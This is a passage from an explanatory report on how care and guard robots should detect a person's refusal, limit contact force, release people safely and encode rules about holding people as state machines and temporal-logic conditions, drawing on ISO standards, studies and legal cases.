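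For bathing, *PrioriTouch* (2025) sets a different comfort limit for each part of the body, using a survey of 98 people about touch on 37 regions. When the robot exceeds a limit, it asks the user for feedback and adjusts. Eight people without visible mobility problems rated it as safer and more comfortable than the alternative. However, a touch can be comfortable and still unwelcome, so comfort limits cannot replace a check for refusal. Similarly, for feeding, *WAFFLE* (2025) uses wearable sensors to estimate when to offer a bite, but that estimate is useful only if the person wants the bite.

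### Other causes of the same signal

A spasm can look much like a deliberate pull. Cao, Tang and Li (2026), in *Offset-Free Patient-Torque Estimation for a Knee Rehabilitation Exoskeleton*, simulated a powered knee brace. Its software labels any torque that helps the planned motion "assist" and any that opposes it "resist/spasm", then cancels the disturbance. That may be the right response to a spasm, but it would overpower a patient who wanted to stop. Cao, Tang and Li say they have not validated the software as a way to recognise intent.

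Tremor causes a milder form of the same problem. *A Transparent 3-DoF Assistive Device for Upper-Limb Tremor and Ataxia Compensation* (2026) reports that the best device in an earlier review also removed 17% of the user's voluntary movement.

Muscle sensors may help robots distinguish a change of mind from weakness, though few residents will wear them to get dressed. A robot that confuses the two can give people help they don't want or withhold help they need. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Gated Joint Estimation of Intention and Capability for Assist-as-Needed Upper-Limb Robots*, tested a wearable arm robot on nine healthy people. The software treated continued pushing against the planned path as a new intention, and active muscles that produced less torque than expected as a sign that the person needed more help. Separating the two cut the average tracking error from 0.041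 to 0.017 radians.

A person may also push a robot to correct it. Most controllers treat a push as a disturbance, and the arm springs back to its old path when the person lets go. Robohub's *Learning robot objectives from physical human interaction* (2018) describes a robot that instead learned from pushes, for example to hold a cup upright. Ten participants needed less effort to correct this robot than to correct one that did not learn. In *Adaptive Motion Planning via Contact-Based Intent Inference for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), a person used brief touches to steer an arm around an obstacle its camera could not see.

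Learning from corrections is clearly better than springing back, but it can lead a care robot to mistake a refusal for a correction. If a resident pushes the sleeve away, the software may treat the push as a request for a different route to her shoulder. It has to allow for the possibility that she doesn't want the sleeve on at all, and the robot should ask before it tries a new route.

Researchers have studied several other confusions less:

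| What happens | Why it looks like resistance | What might reveal the cause |
|---|---|---|
| A resident stumbles | She grabs the arm and drags it down | Her whole body is falling, and the pull is downwards |
| A child plays | He blocks and shoves the robot | He laughs and comes back when it retreats |
| A sleeve hurts | She jerks her arm away | She cries out, or pulls away at the same joint angle each time |
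| A man is deaf | He walks on after a spoken order | He responds to text or a gesture |
| A woman speaks another language | She answers but does not comply | She complies when the robot repeats the request in her language |

The robot often does not need to know why a person is resisting before it acts. For example, it should stop pulling whether the resident is in pain or refusing. Not obeying a spoken order should never count as resistance by itself, because the person may not have heard or understood it.

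Mistaking a toy gun for a real one is more dangerous. Colledanchise (2021), in *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots*, imagines a police drone that finds people playing a shooting game in an empty building and uses a Taser on one of them. Humans make this mistake too, and Colledanchise mentions police in Sweden who shot dead a disabled man carrying a toy gun. Software can also be wrong when its confidence score is high. In one of Colledanchise's tests, image-recognition software labelled a printed picture of a fire extinguisher as a fire extinguisher with 94% confidence.

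### How many alarms are wrong

Suppose a robot helps 1,000 people get dressed and 50 of them resist. Its detector catches 95% of those who resist and wrongly flags 5% of the other 950. On average, it raises 47.5 true alarms and 47.5 false ones, so half of its alarms are false even though it classifies 95% of people correctly.

If the robot stops at every alarm, the false alarms take up only 24 minutes over 1,000 dressings, at 30 seconds each. If it uses more force at every alarm, half of that force falls on people who did not resist and half on people who are refusing to get dressed, which would almost never justify more force.

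The share of correct alarms depends heavily on how many people resist:

| People who resist, per 1,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 10 | about 50 | 16% |
| 50 | about 48 | about 48 | 50% |
| 200 | 190 | 40 | 83% |

A buyer should therefore ask how common resistance was in the manufacturer's tests. If half the trials involved resistance, as might happen in a laboratory, 95% of the alarms would have been correct, and the buyer could badly misjudge how the robot will perform in a care home.

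The buyer should also ask whether the 5% false-alarm rate is per dressing or per check. If the rate is per check and errors are independent, software that checks once a second for a minute would raise a false alarm in about 95% of dressings. Real errors are not independent, so the figure would be lower, but it could still be far above 5%.

A gun detector in Baltimore County, Maryland, shows how a real system performs when the event it looks for is rare. The Banner reported that the detector, made by Omnilert, had sent school staff thousands of alerts since 2023 and that fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, points out that the other alerts weren't all errors, since some showed replica weapons or objects worth a closer look. Omnilert's reviewers had already filtered out 96% of what the software first flagged.

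This system produced the October 2025 false alarm outside Kenwood High School, when it flagged a student's bag of crisps as a possible gun. The state's education inspector general found that the student's hand movement and the way he held the bag had contributed to the alert. According to a lawsuit that he and three friends filed in November 2026, the software put the probability of a gun at 90%. Safety staff cancelled the alert within two minutes. But Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) confirmed that the principal, unaware of the cancellation, reported the alert to a police officer 11 minutes later, and that police arrived six minutes after that. The students say officers pointed guns at them, handcuffed them and searched them.

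Staff checked the alarm and correctly cancelled it, but it still led to force because the original picture kept circulating. Cancelling a robot's alarm should withdraw it everywhere, and any human who authorises force should be looking at the live scene.

Frequent false alarms can also lead people to switch a detector off. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that a school disabled its system because it kept mistaking everyday items for guns. Care staff might do the same with a refusal detector that interrupted every wash, so even harmless false stops are worth reducing.

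### Lowering force but not raising it

These numbers support a design rule that uncertain evidence may lower the force a robot uses but may not raise it. A doubtful sign of resistance is enough for the robot to pause, loosen its grip or call a carer. If a camera labels someone "aggressive", the robot may back away, but it may not grip harder or aim a spray because of that label.

The rule follows from one mistake being much worse than the other. Suppose that continuing to dress a woman who is refusing is 99 times as bad as pausing needlessly. The robot then does less harm on average if it stops whenever the chance that she is refusing exceeds 1%. The exact ratio is a matter of judgement, but any plausible ratio puts the threshold for stopping far below 50%.

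Suppose a robot uses two detectors like the one above, one based on force and one on video, and their errors are independent. If the robot stops when either raises an alarm, it misses one refusal in 400 instead of one in 20, while false stops rise from about 48 to 93 per 1,000 dressings. That is probably a good trade. In practice the gain would be smaller, because some events, such as a spasm, can cause errors in both detectors.

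The main objection to stopping is that it can also harm people. If the robot suddenly goes slack while helping a resident out of a chair, the resident may fall, and one who refuses halfway through a bath may get cold. Even a fallback meant to keep someone safe can injure them. In Cao and colleagues' simulation, tight torque limits sometimes left the controller with no permitted action, and its emergency routine then drove the knee joint into its mechanical stop at high speed.

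A robot therefore cannot always lower force by switching off, because it may have to keep supporting someone. The rule requires only that it stop pursuing its task immediately, which it can do while still supporting the person.

Catching a falling person remains an exception. The robot must add force before it can be certain the person is falling, so the catch should be gentle enough that a mistaken one does little harm. A manufacturer should report how many falls its robot catches and how often it grabs someone who was only sitting down quickly.

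The objection is harder to answer when a third person is in danger. If a patient is choking a nurse, a robot that waits for a human to confirm the attack may act too late. Letting the robot decide alone would be worse in most settings, because attacks are so rare. If one encounter in 10,000 is an attack, a detector with the same error rates would wrongly flag about 500 people for each attacker it caught. Even a detector that wrongly flagged only one person in 1,000 would raise ten false alarms for every attack. An owner who expects violence therefore needs staff close enough to confirm an alarm within seconds and step in themselves.

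## Limiting the force of contact and letting go safely

A robot is usually still touching a resident when it detects that she is pulling away. It has to limit how hard it presses and then let go without dropping or hurting her. Engineers have published detailed limits on contact force, but they developed them for accidental collisions between robots and factory workers.

### Where the limits come from

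The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the best-known figures in *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016), usually called ISO/TS 15066. The document distinguishes two kinds of contact. In transient contact, the body part can recoil or pull back, as when a moving robot arm knocks someone's shoulder. In quasi-static contact, the robot can clamp the body part against something else, such as a wall.

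The limits are based on pain. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) traces many of them to a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed slowly on 29 parts of the body in 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. DGUV, Germany's association of accident insurers, says in *Medical/biomechanical requirements* that the strain on a worker should stay below the point where pressure becomes painful or, for some risks, where slight swelling or bruising begins. The specification generally allows at least twice as much force for contact lasting less than half a second.

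The limits for the chest are 140 newtons for sustained contact, about the weight of 14 kilograms, and 280 newtons for a brief blow. The sustained limit is 160 newtons for the wrist and forearm and 65 newtons for the face. The specification includes no doubled limit for brief blows to the face or skull, and under it designers should prevent contact there wherever they reasonably can.

Pressure has a separate limit from force, which for the breastbone is 120 newtons per square centimetre. A broad pad pressing with 100 newtons would meet both the force and pressure limits. The corner of a tool pressing with the same force on half a square centimetre would exert 200 newtons per square centimetre and exceed the pressure limit.

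### How fast a robot may move

A robot can do little to soften a blow once it has started. With the specification's figures for the chest, the force peaks about 0.03 seconds after first touch if the robot's effective mass (the share of its mass that takes part in the collision) is 10 kilograms, and after 0.05 seconds if it is 60. The robot must therefore be moving slowly enough before it touches anyone, so the specification converts each force limit into a speed limit.

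The calculation treats the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, which represents the flesh. At the moment of greatest compression, the spring has absorbed an energy of ½μv², where v is the speed at which the two met and μ combines their masses. A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F stores F²/2k. Setting these equal gives the highest permitted speed:

v = F / √(μk), where 1/μ = 1/m(person) + 1/m(robot)

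*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the specification's values. For the chest, the stiffness k is 25,000 newtons per metre and the person's effective mass is 40 kilograms. With a 10-kilogram robot, the reduced mass μ is 8 kilograms, and a force limit of 280 newtons gives a speed limit of 0.63 metres per second. With a 60-kilogram robot, μ is 24 kilograms and the speed limit falls to 0.36 metres per second, about a quarter of walking pace.

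The same calculation gives these limits for other parts of the body, in metres per second:

| Body part | 10 kg robot, part free to recoil | 60 kg robot, part free to recoil | 60 kg robot, part trapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Abdomen | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| Forearm or wrist | 1.24 | 1.15 | 0.10 |
| Hand | 1.36 | 1.33 | 0.07 |
| Lower leg | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The last column uses the sustained force limit and treats the person's mass as infinite, which Zanella and colleagues recommend when a body part cannot move away. The difference is greatest for light body parts. A wrist against a bed rail takes the full impact, most of which a free wrist would avoid by moving, so the permitted speed falls by more than 90%.

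The specification is unclear about a brief blow to a trapped part of the body. *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), a paper on how people interpret the specification, notes that such a blow is quasi-static because the person cannot recoil, but transient because it is short. It sets out four ways to assess the risk. Using the doubled force limit would double the speeds in the last column, so a manufacturer should state which interpretation it chose. The lower speed is the sensible choice for a robot that works around beds and chairs.

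The robot's effective mass is also uncertain. The specification's simple rule is to add half the mass of the moving parts to the mass of whatever the robot is carrying, so an empty arm with 20 kilograms of moving parts counts as 10 kilograms. Zanella and colleagues warn that this rule is often too cautious but can be unsafe in some arm positions. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi designed software that makes an arm respond to contact as if it were lighter, which permits higher speeds. Near frail people, it would be safer to calculate with the real mass, since the arm responds with its full mass again if the software fails.

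The half-mass rule suits an arm on a fixed base, but a patrol robot moves as a whole, so its full mass counts. A 400-pound robot could touch an adult's chest at no more than about 0.31 metres per second. The specification has no figures for toddlers.

### When the person is the one moving

The v in the formula is the speed at which the robot and the person approach each other, so the force can exceed 280 newtons even when the robot is stationary. If a struggling man throws himself chest first at a stationary robot at 1 metre per second, the formula predicts a force of about 450 newtons with a 10-kilogram robot and 775 with a 60-kilogram one.

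To stay within the limit, the heavier robot would have to detect him approaching and back away at 0.64 metres per second. It cannot do that if it is holding him or has a wall behind it. A hand or forearm moving at 1 metre per second would stay within the limits, but someone lashing out can easily swing a fist several times faster.

No rule can therefore guarantee that contact will stay below 280 newtons. A rule can limit what the robot contributes, such as its speed and the force of its motors, but the rest depends on how the robot is built. Padding helps because it lowers the stiffness k. If a pad behaved like a simple spring, it would have to compress by just under 2 centimetres to keep the man's collision with the 10-kilogram robot within the limit, and by 7 or 8 centimetres with the 60-kilogram robot.

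### What the standards cover

None of these standards was written for a robot that holds someone against their will. ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot installations, includes the limits from ISO/TS 15066 unchanged in an annex, but it does not apply to law enforcement or health care (ISO, 2025). Care robots have their own standard, ISO 13482 (*Robots and robotic devices*, 2014), which ISO is revising. ISO is also drafting a standard for robots that must balance and a report on machines in general, *Safety of machinery — Mechanical limit determination for physical contacts* (2025).

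| Document | Made for | Leaves out | Status in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/TS 15066 | Industrial robots working beside people | All other robots | Published in 2016, under revision |
| ISO 10218-2 | Industrial robot installations | Police work, health care, lifting people, places open to the public | Published in February 2025 |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots | Medical devices, flying robots, "military or public force" robots | Published in 2014, still current |
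| ISO 13482, revised | Service robots, personal and commercial | Industrial and medical uses | Final draft, awaiting approval |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that must balance | Places open to the public, robots steered entirely by an operator | Committee draft |
| ISO 21260 | Machinery that touches adults | The head and neck, falls after contact | Draft, sent back to the committee in February 2026 |

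Work on a replacement for ISO/TS 15066 began in June 2025, according to *Collaborative Safety*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. The first part will cover the thresholds. DGUV has submitted newer measurements of blunt and semi-sharp impacts, which should show whether doubling the limit for short contact was justified.

Police robots and the school drones fall outside both the industrial and the personal care standards. The formula would allow the drones to touch an adult's chest at about 2.5 miles per hour, but their pilots plan to hit an attacker at 60 miles per hour. A private guard's robot may come under ISO 13482, but Salvini, Paez-Granados and Billard (2021) argue in *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces* that the 2014 edition lacks requirements to protect pedestrians and bystanders.

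The revision may not fill these gaps. Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, objects that it sets no limits and proposes no testing methods, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). The second objection is slightly too strong, since the contents of the 2024 draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, include example tests for braking distance and for robots that board lifts. But those tests would not help anyone judge how a robot should handle a resident who is fighting it. The draft also has no requirements for carrying people, so anyone building a robot to carry residents to the bath will have to look elsewhere, probably to the rules for medical devices.

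The draft report on machinery sets lower force limits than ISO/TS 15066. It limits sustained contact to 22 newtons, or 43 if the same person experiences it no more than once a day. These figures match the draft's pressure limits multiplied by 0.8 square centimetres, the smallest contact area it considers, so they are not directly comparable with the ISO/TS 15066 limit of 140 newtons on the chest. A stricter limit for repeated contact is still useful in care, where a robot may touch the same person every morning for years.

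### Why a limit for bumps does not permit holding

ISO/TS 15066 limits the force of sustained contact but not its duration, because its drafters expected a trapped worker to be freed quickly. A robot could therefore grip a person's wrist with 150 newtons for hours and still comply with the force limit. The dressing robot that Rafiq and colleagues tested paused at 35 newtons.

The duration of contact matters because pressure well below the pain threshold can damage skin if it lasts for hours, which is why nurses turn patients who cannot turn themselves. The Mainz researchers measured only the point at which a slow press began to hurt.

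A hold needs its own force limit and a timer, because limiting energy does not limit grip force. Zanella and colleagues describe controllers with an "energy tank", a running total of the energy the motors may still put into the robot's movement. In one version, the total also includes energy that a person adds by pushing the robot. This suits collisions, where the flesh of the chest can absorb only about 1.6 joules before the force passes 280 newtons. But a gripper clamped around a motionless arm does no mechanical work on it, so the tank never runs out, however tight the grip.

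The permitted force for holding someone by the neck, chest, back or abdomen should be zero, mainly because the person may be unable to breathe. People have died while staff restrained them. The sustained chest limit is equivalent to a 14-kilogram weight lying on the person, and the pain tests did not measure whether anyone could breathe under that weight for ten minutes.

The limits may also be too high for frail people. Zanella and colleagues reason that pain begins before injury, so a limit based on pain should prevent injury too. That is plausible for a healthy worker, but an old woman's skin may tear when a carer peels off a plaster. Skin like hers often tears when something drags sideways across it, and the specification's figures do not cover that kind of contact. The draft report on machinery has a separate category for sliding contact. Someone who is sedated or has dementia may also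 be unable to show that a grip hurts.

A force that is harmless to the skin can still injure a joint. Suppose the resident's elbow is bent and a gripper drags her hand sideways, 30 centimetres from the elbow, with 100 newtons, which is below the wrist limit of 160 newtons. That twists her upper arm with 30 newton-metres, about as much as a mechanic uses to tighten a bicycle pedal. The draft revision of ISO 13482 has a clause on joint injuries, but only for robots that people wear. A robot that grips people also needs limits on twisting and on how far it may move each joint.

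A force below the sustained limit could push someone over. If a robot presses on the chest of a 60-kilogram woman, 1.2 metres above the floor, when her weight is centred 10 centimetres in front of her heels, she will tip backwards at about 50 newtons unless she steps back. That is roughly a third of the sustained limit. If there is a wall behind her she won't fall, but the robot can then crush her against it.

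No standard gives a safe force for holding a person who struggles. A cautious designer could set the limit low enough that the weakest intended user can pull away. A robot with that limit could steady a resident or slow her down at the top of a staircase, but could not keep her there if she was determined to leave.

### Robots that carry on after a light touch

Banning all contact would make many robots useless. In 2021, Shen Li and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described a planner for a robot that helps someone into a jacket. It treats a movement as safe if the robot will either avoid hitting the person or hit them too gently to cause harm. Without the second option, uncertainty about how the person will move can leave the robot with no permitted path, so it stops before the jacket is on.

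Robots in crowds have the same difficulty, which engineers call the freezing robot problem. In *Unfreezing Social Navigation*, Paez-Granados, Gupta and Billard (2022) built a controller that limits contact force and lets the robot give way and slide past someone it bumps into. They tested it on Qolo, a device that carries a standing rider. When a pedestrian deliberately got in its way, the robot got past at less than 1 metre per second and kept the force within 9 newtons of the set limit.

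Stopping suddenly in a crowd can be dangerous, because the people behind may trip over the robot. In *Target Reaching Behaviour for Unfreezing the Robot* (2020), the humanoid robot Pepper touches people to get through a crowd, but only on parts of the body where touch is socially acceptable. *Learning Contact-based Navigation in Crowds* (2023) also uses contact, with a planner trained in simulation.

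These methods work well for a commuter who hasn't noticed the robot. They are less suitable for someone blocking it on purpose, because sliding past him overrides his resistance, however lightly. Force sensor readings may be similar in both cases. A reasonable compromise is to let the robot brush past once, but make it stop if the person steps in front of it again or pushes back. If stopping would block a moving crowd, the robot can pull over.

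A dressing robot needs a stricter rule. It may continue after an accidental touch on the elbow if the resident is cooperating, but it must stop if she has refused.

### How to let go

An emergency stop usually cuts power to the motors. This is normally safe in a factory, because the arm stops and nobody is relying on it. But if the robot is gripping a person, the result depends on the mechanism.

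If the motor alone holds up a patient lift, cutting the power drops the patient. Someone who falls half a metre lands at more than 3 metres per second. Patient lifts therefore use brakes, or screw drives that the load cannot turn backwards, and many have a manual control for lowering the patient when the power fails. A hydraulic lift can let fluid out through a narrow valve, so that gravity lowers the patient gently without electricity. At 5 centimetres per second, lowering the patient half a metre takes ten seconds. A rule that requires immediate release would be dangerous here, so it should instead require the robot to start lowering the patient immediately.

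Robot arms often have brakes that lock when the power goes off, so an arm that has pinned someone against a bed stays where it is. The arm should either be easy to push away by hand without power or have a brake release that a carer can reach.

Designers face a similar choice with grippers. Many industrial grippers stay closed during a power failure so that they don't drop a part. A gripper that closes around a wrist should open instead, for example with a spring that opens it unless power holds it shut. A magnetic coupling that separates above a set pull would work even if the software had crashed. Neither design suits a gripper that bears someone's weight, so it is better to support people from underneath, with a seat or a padded cradle, than to grip them.

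Humanoids are the hardest case. IEEE (2025), an engineers' association's report on standards for humanoids, points out that most robot standards assume the machine is fixed in place or stable on its own. A two-legged robot usually has to keep making small corrections to stay upright, and it falls if it loses power. If a 1.6-metre humanoid fell rigidly, pivoting at its feet, its head would hit the floor at nearly 7 metres per second.

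The review *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) found growing interest in controllers that cope with hardware failures and falls. A humanoid with some power left could crouch or kneel before switching off, and a reserve battery would help ensure this. If it must fall, it should fall away from people. It should not hold anyone while standing on two legs, because a person who pulls hard could pull it down on themselves. For care work, a wide wheeled base that stays upright without power is a simpler solution, though it can't climb stairs.

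When the power and software are working, a safe release could follow this order:

1. The robot stops its task and lets its arm move with the person.
2. It checks whether it is carrying any of her weight.
3. If it is, it lowers her onto a bed, a chair or the floor, and waits until its sensors show that the surface is supporting her.
4. It opens the gripper, checks that nothing is caught, and moves away slowly along a clear path.
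5. It calls a carer, if it has not already done so.

If a resident is leaning back and pulling hard when the gripper opens suddenly, she may fall. The arm should move with her and reduce its pull over perhaps half a second before the gripper opens. This slightly prolongs an unwanted hold, so the designer should limit how long it can last. If someone's breathing is at risk, the robot should take its weight off immediately.

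In the cardigan case, the robot can let go of the cloth. It should not drag the half-worn sleeve back down her arm, because she might resist that too, and a carer can sort out the cardigan later. The robot should check behind itself before it retreats, since the noise may have drawn another resident.

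## Writing the rules so that a machine can enforce them

A specification turns the choices about who may use force, when and how much into conditions that software can test, such as whether a nurse has authorised a hold or whether a gripper is pulling with more than 10 newtons. Software cannot test whether force is "reasonable". The numbers below are illustrations, since each owner would have to set them for a particular machine and the people it meets.

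### The states and the moves between them

A common form for such a specification is a state machine. The robot is always in one of a few states, and the specification lists the permitted moves between them. A robot that deals with people who may resist needs about six:

| State | What the robot does | Most force from its motors | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step back | Moves away, stays quiet and watches | None | Nothing |
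| Talk | Speaks from at least 2 metres away | None | Nobody has told it to leave |
| Light contact | Helps or guides with a part the person can push aside | 15 N | The person's agreement, or imminent serious harm |
| Hold | Resists the person's movement, or blocks the way | 30 N | All four conditions below |
| Release | Lowers the person if necessary, lets go and moves off | Only what supports their weight | Nothing |
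| Call a human | Alerts staff, alongside any other state | None | Nothing |

The two force limits are close to the thresholds of the dressing robot that Rafiq and colleagues tested. Blocking a person's way counts as a hold.

The robot may start a hold only if all of these are true:

1. Someone faces imminent and serious physical harm.
2. The robot has warned the person and given them time to respond, or the harm would come first.
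3. Milder means have failed, or plainly would not work.
4. A named human with the legal power to do so has authorised this particular hold.

In code, this is a single line:

may_hold = danger AND (warned OR no_time) AND milder_means_exhausted AND authorised

Each input can be true, false or unknown, and "unknown" counts as false when the robot is deciding whether to use more force. While holding a person, the robot keeps checking for danger and authority, and it releases the person when either ends.

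Damage to the robot never counts as danger. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (2023) recommends that robot companies publicly state that a human's physical well-being always matters more than the robot's. A self-defence exception is easy to write by accident. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which tests written principles for robots, includes a rule against starting violence "unless in immediate self-defense". An automatic procedure for revising the rules identified those words as a loophole for harming people and narrowed them.

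Each state sets the most force the robot may use, so the robot need not pass through the states in order. If a nurse has authorised a hold and a man is stepping in front of a bus, the robot can go straight from talking to holding. It needs no permission to move to a lower state, and even an uncertain sign of resistance is enough to trigger that move. After releasing someone, the robot must establish the danger again and get new authorisation before another hold.

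### Why waiting never raises the level

The only time condition for a hold is that the robot must wait after a warning. Elapsed time can delay a move to a higher level of force but can never trigger one.

The Fourth Circuit's *Estate of Armstrong v. Village of Pinehurst* (2016) concerned police officers who escalated after a short wait. Welty summarises the facts in *Fourth Circuit Issues a Major Opinion on the Use of Tasers*. Ronald Armstrong, who was mentally ill, fled a hospital's emergency department in North Carolina. A doctor found him a danger to himself but not to others and signed papers to commit him. When three officers closed in, he sat down and wrapped himself around a signpost.

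The officers tried to pry him loose for about 30 seconds. They warned him, and then one of them used a Taser on him several times in a mode meant to cause pain, but he held on. The officers and hospital guards eventually pulled him off by hand, pinned him down and handcuffed him. He became unresponsive and essentially died at the scene.

The court ruled that using the Taser was excessive force, but gave the officers immunity because the law had been unclear. It accepted that some force was justified, since Armstrong had earlier wandered into traffic. But Judge Stephanie Thacker wrote that the force needed to stop someone from fleeing when he is refusing to move is "quite limited", according to Courthouse News.

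The officers could have claimed three of the four conditions for a hold, since they had legal authority, had warned him, and had tried talking and pulling. The fourth condition, immediate danger, was missing, and another 30 seconds of clinging to a post would not have created it. A robot that treated failed persuasion as a reason for force would make the same mistake with everyone who was deaf, confused or stubborn.

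Waiting can be dangerous. A patient who sits outside in the snow for an hour may freeze. The robot should then respond to the cold, which it can measure or a nurse can report. If only the elapsed time changes, the permitted level of force should stay the same.

After a long wait, the robot should instead call for help or give up the task. Rafiq and colleagues programmed their robot to abandon dressing if it could not free a snagged sleeve within 40 seconds. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar rule for a care robot, which alerts a nurse if it has not gently woken a sleeping patient for a meal within five minutes.

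### Rules about what happens over time

The state machine determines what a robot may do at a given moment. Other rules concern sequences of events, such as what must follow a refusal and how soon. Engineers write these in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must or must not happen over time.

In a simple example from *VASO* (2026), a wheeled robot must stop at the next step whenever it observes people. This rule may suit a delivery cart, but it would prevent a care robot from ever approaching its patient.

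The main rule for a robot in contact with someone could be:

G( (resisting AND NOT danger) → F[0, 0.3 s] (force < 10 N) )

G means "always" and F means "eventually", here within 0.3 seconds. So whenever the robot detects resistance and nobody is in danger, the contact force must fall below 10 newtons within that time.

A second rule governs holds:

G( (holding AND NOT (danger AND authorised)) → F[0, 0.5 s] releasing )

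If the robot is holding someone and either danger or authority is missing, it must start to release them within half a second. The robot could not obey a simpler rule that required both at every moment of a hold, because it would break that rule the instant the danger ended.

A third rule stores refusals:

G( refused → (NOT dressing W cleared) )

After a refusal, the robot does not dress the person until someone clears the refusal. The rule uses W, or "weak until", which allows a refusal to stand permanently. The ordinary "until" of temporal logic would also require someone to clear the refusal eventually, so the robot would break the rule if nobody did.

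Signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for measured quantities, also gives the margin by which a robot obeyed or broke a rule. *Collaborative Object Transportation in Space via Impact Interactions* (2025), which uses it to plan the movements of robots in space, defines this margin. For "force below 10 newtons", the margin at any moment is 10 minus the force in newtons. If the force must "always" be below 10 newtons during an interval, the margin for the rule is the smallest in that interval. If it must "eventually" be below 10 newtons, the margin is the largest.

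Suppose a resident jerks her arm and the robot's sensor reads 40 newtons after 0.1 seconds, 22 after 0.2 and 8 after 0.3. The margins are −30, −12 and 2 newtons. The largest is 2, so the robot obeyed the first rule with 2 newtons to spare. If the sensor can be wrong by 3 newtons, that margin is too small to rely on.

This trace also exposes a gap in the rule. The robot could pull with 30 newtons at 0.4 seconds and still have obeyed it, because the force did fall below 10 once. The designer can close the gap by requiring the force to fall below 10 newtons within 0.3 seconds and then stay there for five seconds:

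F[0, 0.3 s] G[0, 5 s] (force < 10 N)

With the extra reading of 30, the margin becomes −20. Software such as *RTAMT* (2025) computes these margins while a robot is running, so the robot can react to a shrinking margin before it breaks a rule.

### The resident and the sleeve

The robot is in light contact, with the resident's agreement, when she pulls her arm back. Nobody is in danger, so the robot may not hold her, however long she refuses. Under the first rule, it slackens its pull within 0.3 seconds. It then moves to release, letting go of the cloth and backing away. It tells her that it has stopped and that a carer is coming, and it calls the carer.

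A force limit alone would not be enough. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dressing in Motion* that most dressing robots need the person to keep the arm still. Their robot learns from demonstrations on still arms, then uses a camera to track the moving arm and adjust its path. In a study with nine people, three kinds of garment and six patterns of arm movement, it got further with dressing than the alternatives, and participants found it more comfortable.

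But such a robot could keep pulling the sleeve up with less than 10 newtons of force while the resident drew her arm away. The usual measures of success would not detect this. Hao and colleagues asked their volunteers whether the robot was "robust to my arm motion", and a robot that dressed someone against her will might score highly.

The third rule prevents this. While a refusal is stored, the gripper may move with the resident's arm but may not advance the sleeve towards her shoulder. A carer can clear the refusal. The resident can also clear it, but only by clearly asking the robot to go on, perhaps because the sleeve had just caught on her thumb, and not by staying silent.

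If the resident starts to fall as she pulls away, danger becomes true and the robot may support her. Once she is sitting safely, danger becomes false again. Her refusal is still stored, so the robot still may not try again to put the cardigan on her.

### The patient at the hospital door

A confused man in a hospital gown is walking towards the main door, and a receptionist tells a guard robot to stop him. The robot may speak to him at once, but it must not block the door, because confusion is not an imminent danger and a receptionist has no power to authorise restraint. He might be a voluntary patient who is free to leave. The ward has to determine whether staff may lawfully keep him, so the robot calls a nurse rather than inferring the answer from his gown.

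Meanwhile the robot can ask the man where he is going and accompany him at a distance, telling the nurse where they are. In interviews for *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, one argument for putting safety before autonomy was that staff might be unable to find a resident who had left. The study recommends that designers look for ways to protect people without taking away their sense of independence. Walking with the man does both if he tolerates the robot.

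What the robot may do then depends on what happens outside:

| What the man does | Danger? | Hold authorised? | Most the robot may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks out through the lobby | No | No | Talk |
| Stands on the pavement beside a busy road | Unknown | No | Talk |
| Steps in front of a car before the nurse answers | Yes | No | Light contact |
| Steps in front of a car while the nurse is watching and orders a hold | Yes | Yes | Hold |
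| Returns to the pavement, sits down and grips a signpost | No | No longer | Talk |

In the third row, the robot can put out a padded arm that the person could push past. The owner can approve this in advance because the force is so low. The nurse must decide on a hold at that moment, because the United States bans "as needed" orders for holds.

The last row is close to Armstrong's situation. The robot waits and talks, or goes quiet if talking upsets him, and when the nurse arrives, she decides what to do.

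A determined man could break away from a 30-newton hold and be hit by the next car. The hospital could raise the force limit, but the robot would then also hold people harder when it had misjudged the danger. The review *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (2025) quotes the researchers Amanda and Noel Sharkey, who warn that restraining people to keep them from harm "could be a slippery slope towards authoritarian robotics". Having a member of staff near the door would reduce the risk without raising the limit.

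### Exceptions that go wrong

Rules for care robots often take the form "when X happens, do Y, unless Z". Nurses and lawyers can read such rules without knowing temporal logic, but the exceptions can have unintended effects.

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of conflicting rules for a home-care robot. One rule requires the robot to call emergency support within four minutes of finding someone on the floor, but forbids the call during that time if the person does not assent. Another requires it to call within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If a woman on the floor declines help and a smoke alarm sounds a minute later, the robot cannot obey both rules.

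Automated checks also found a worse fault. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the robot would not call for help. Calinescu and colleagues changed the exception to apply only if the person is responsive, and shortened the ban on calling to one minute. The robot then needs a way to check whether she is responsive, such as asking if she is okay. Letting the smoke alarm override her refusal immediately would be simpler still.

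A specification for force should therefore store "has agreed", "has refused" and "has not answered" separately. If someone has not answered, the robot does not have permission to dress them, but it should not withhold help for that reason if they have collapsed.

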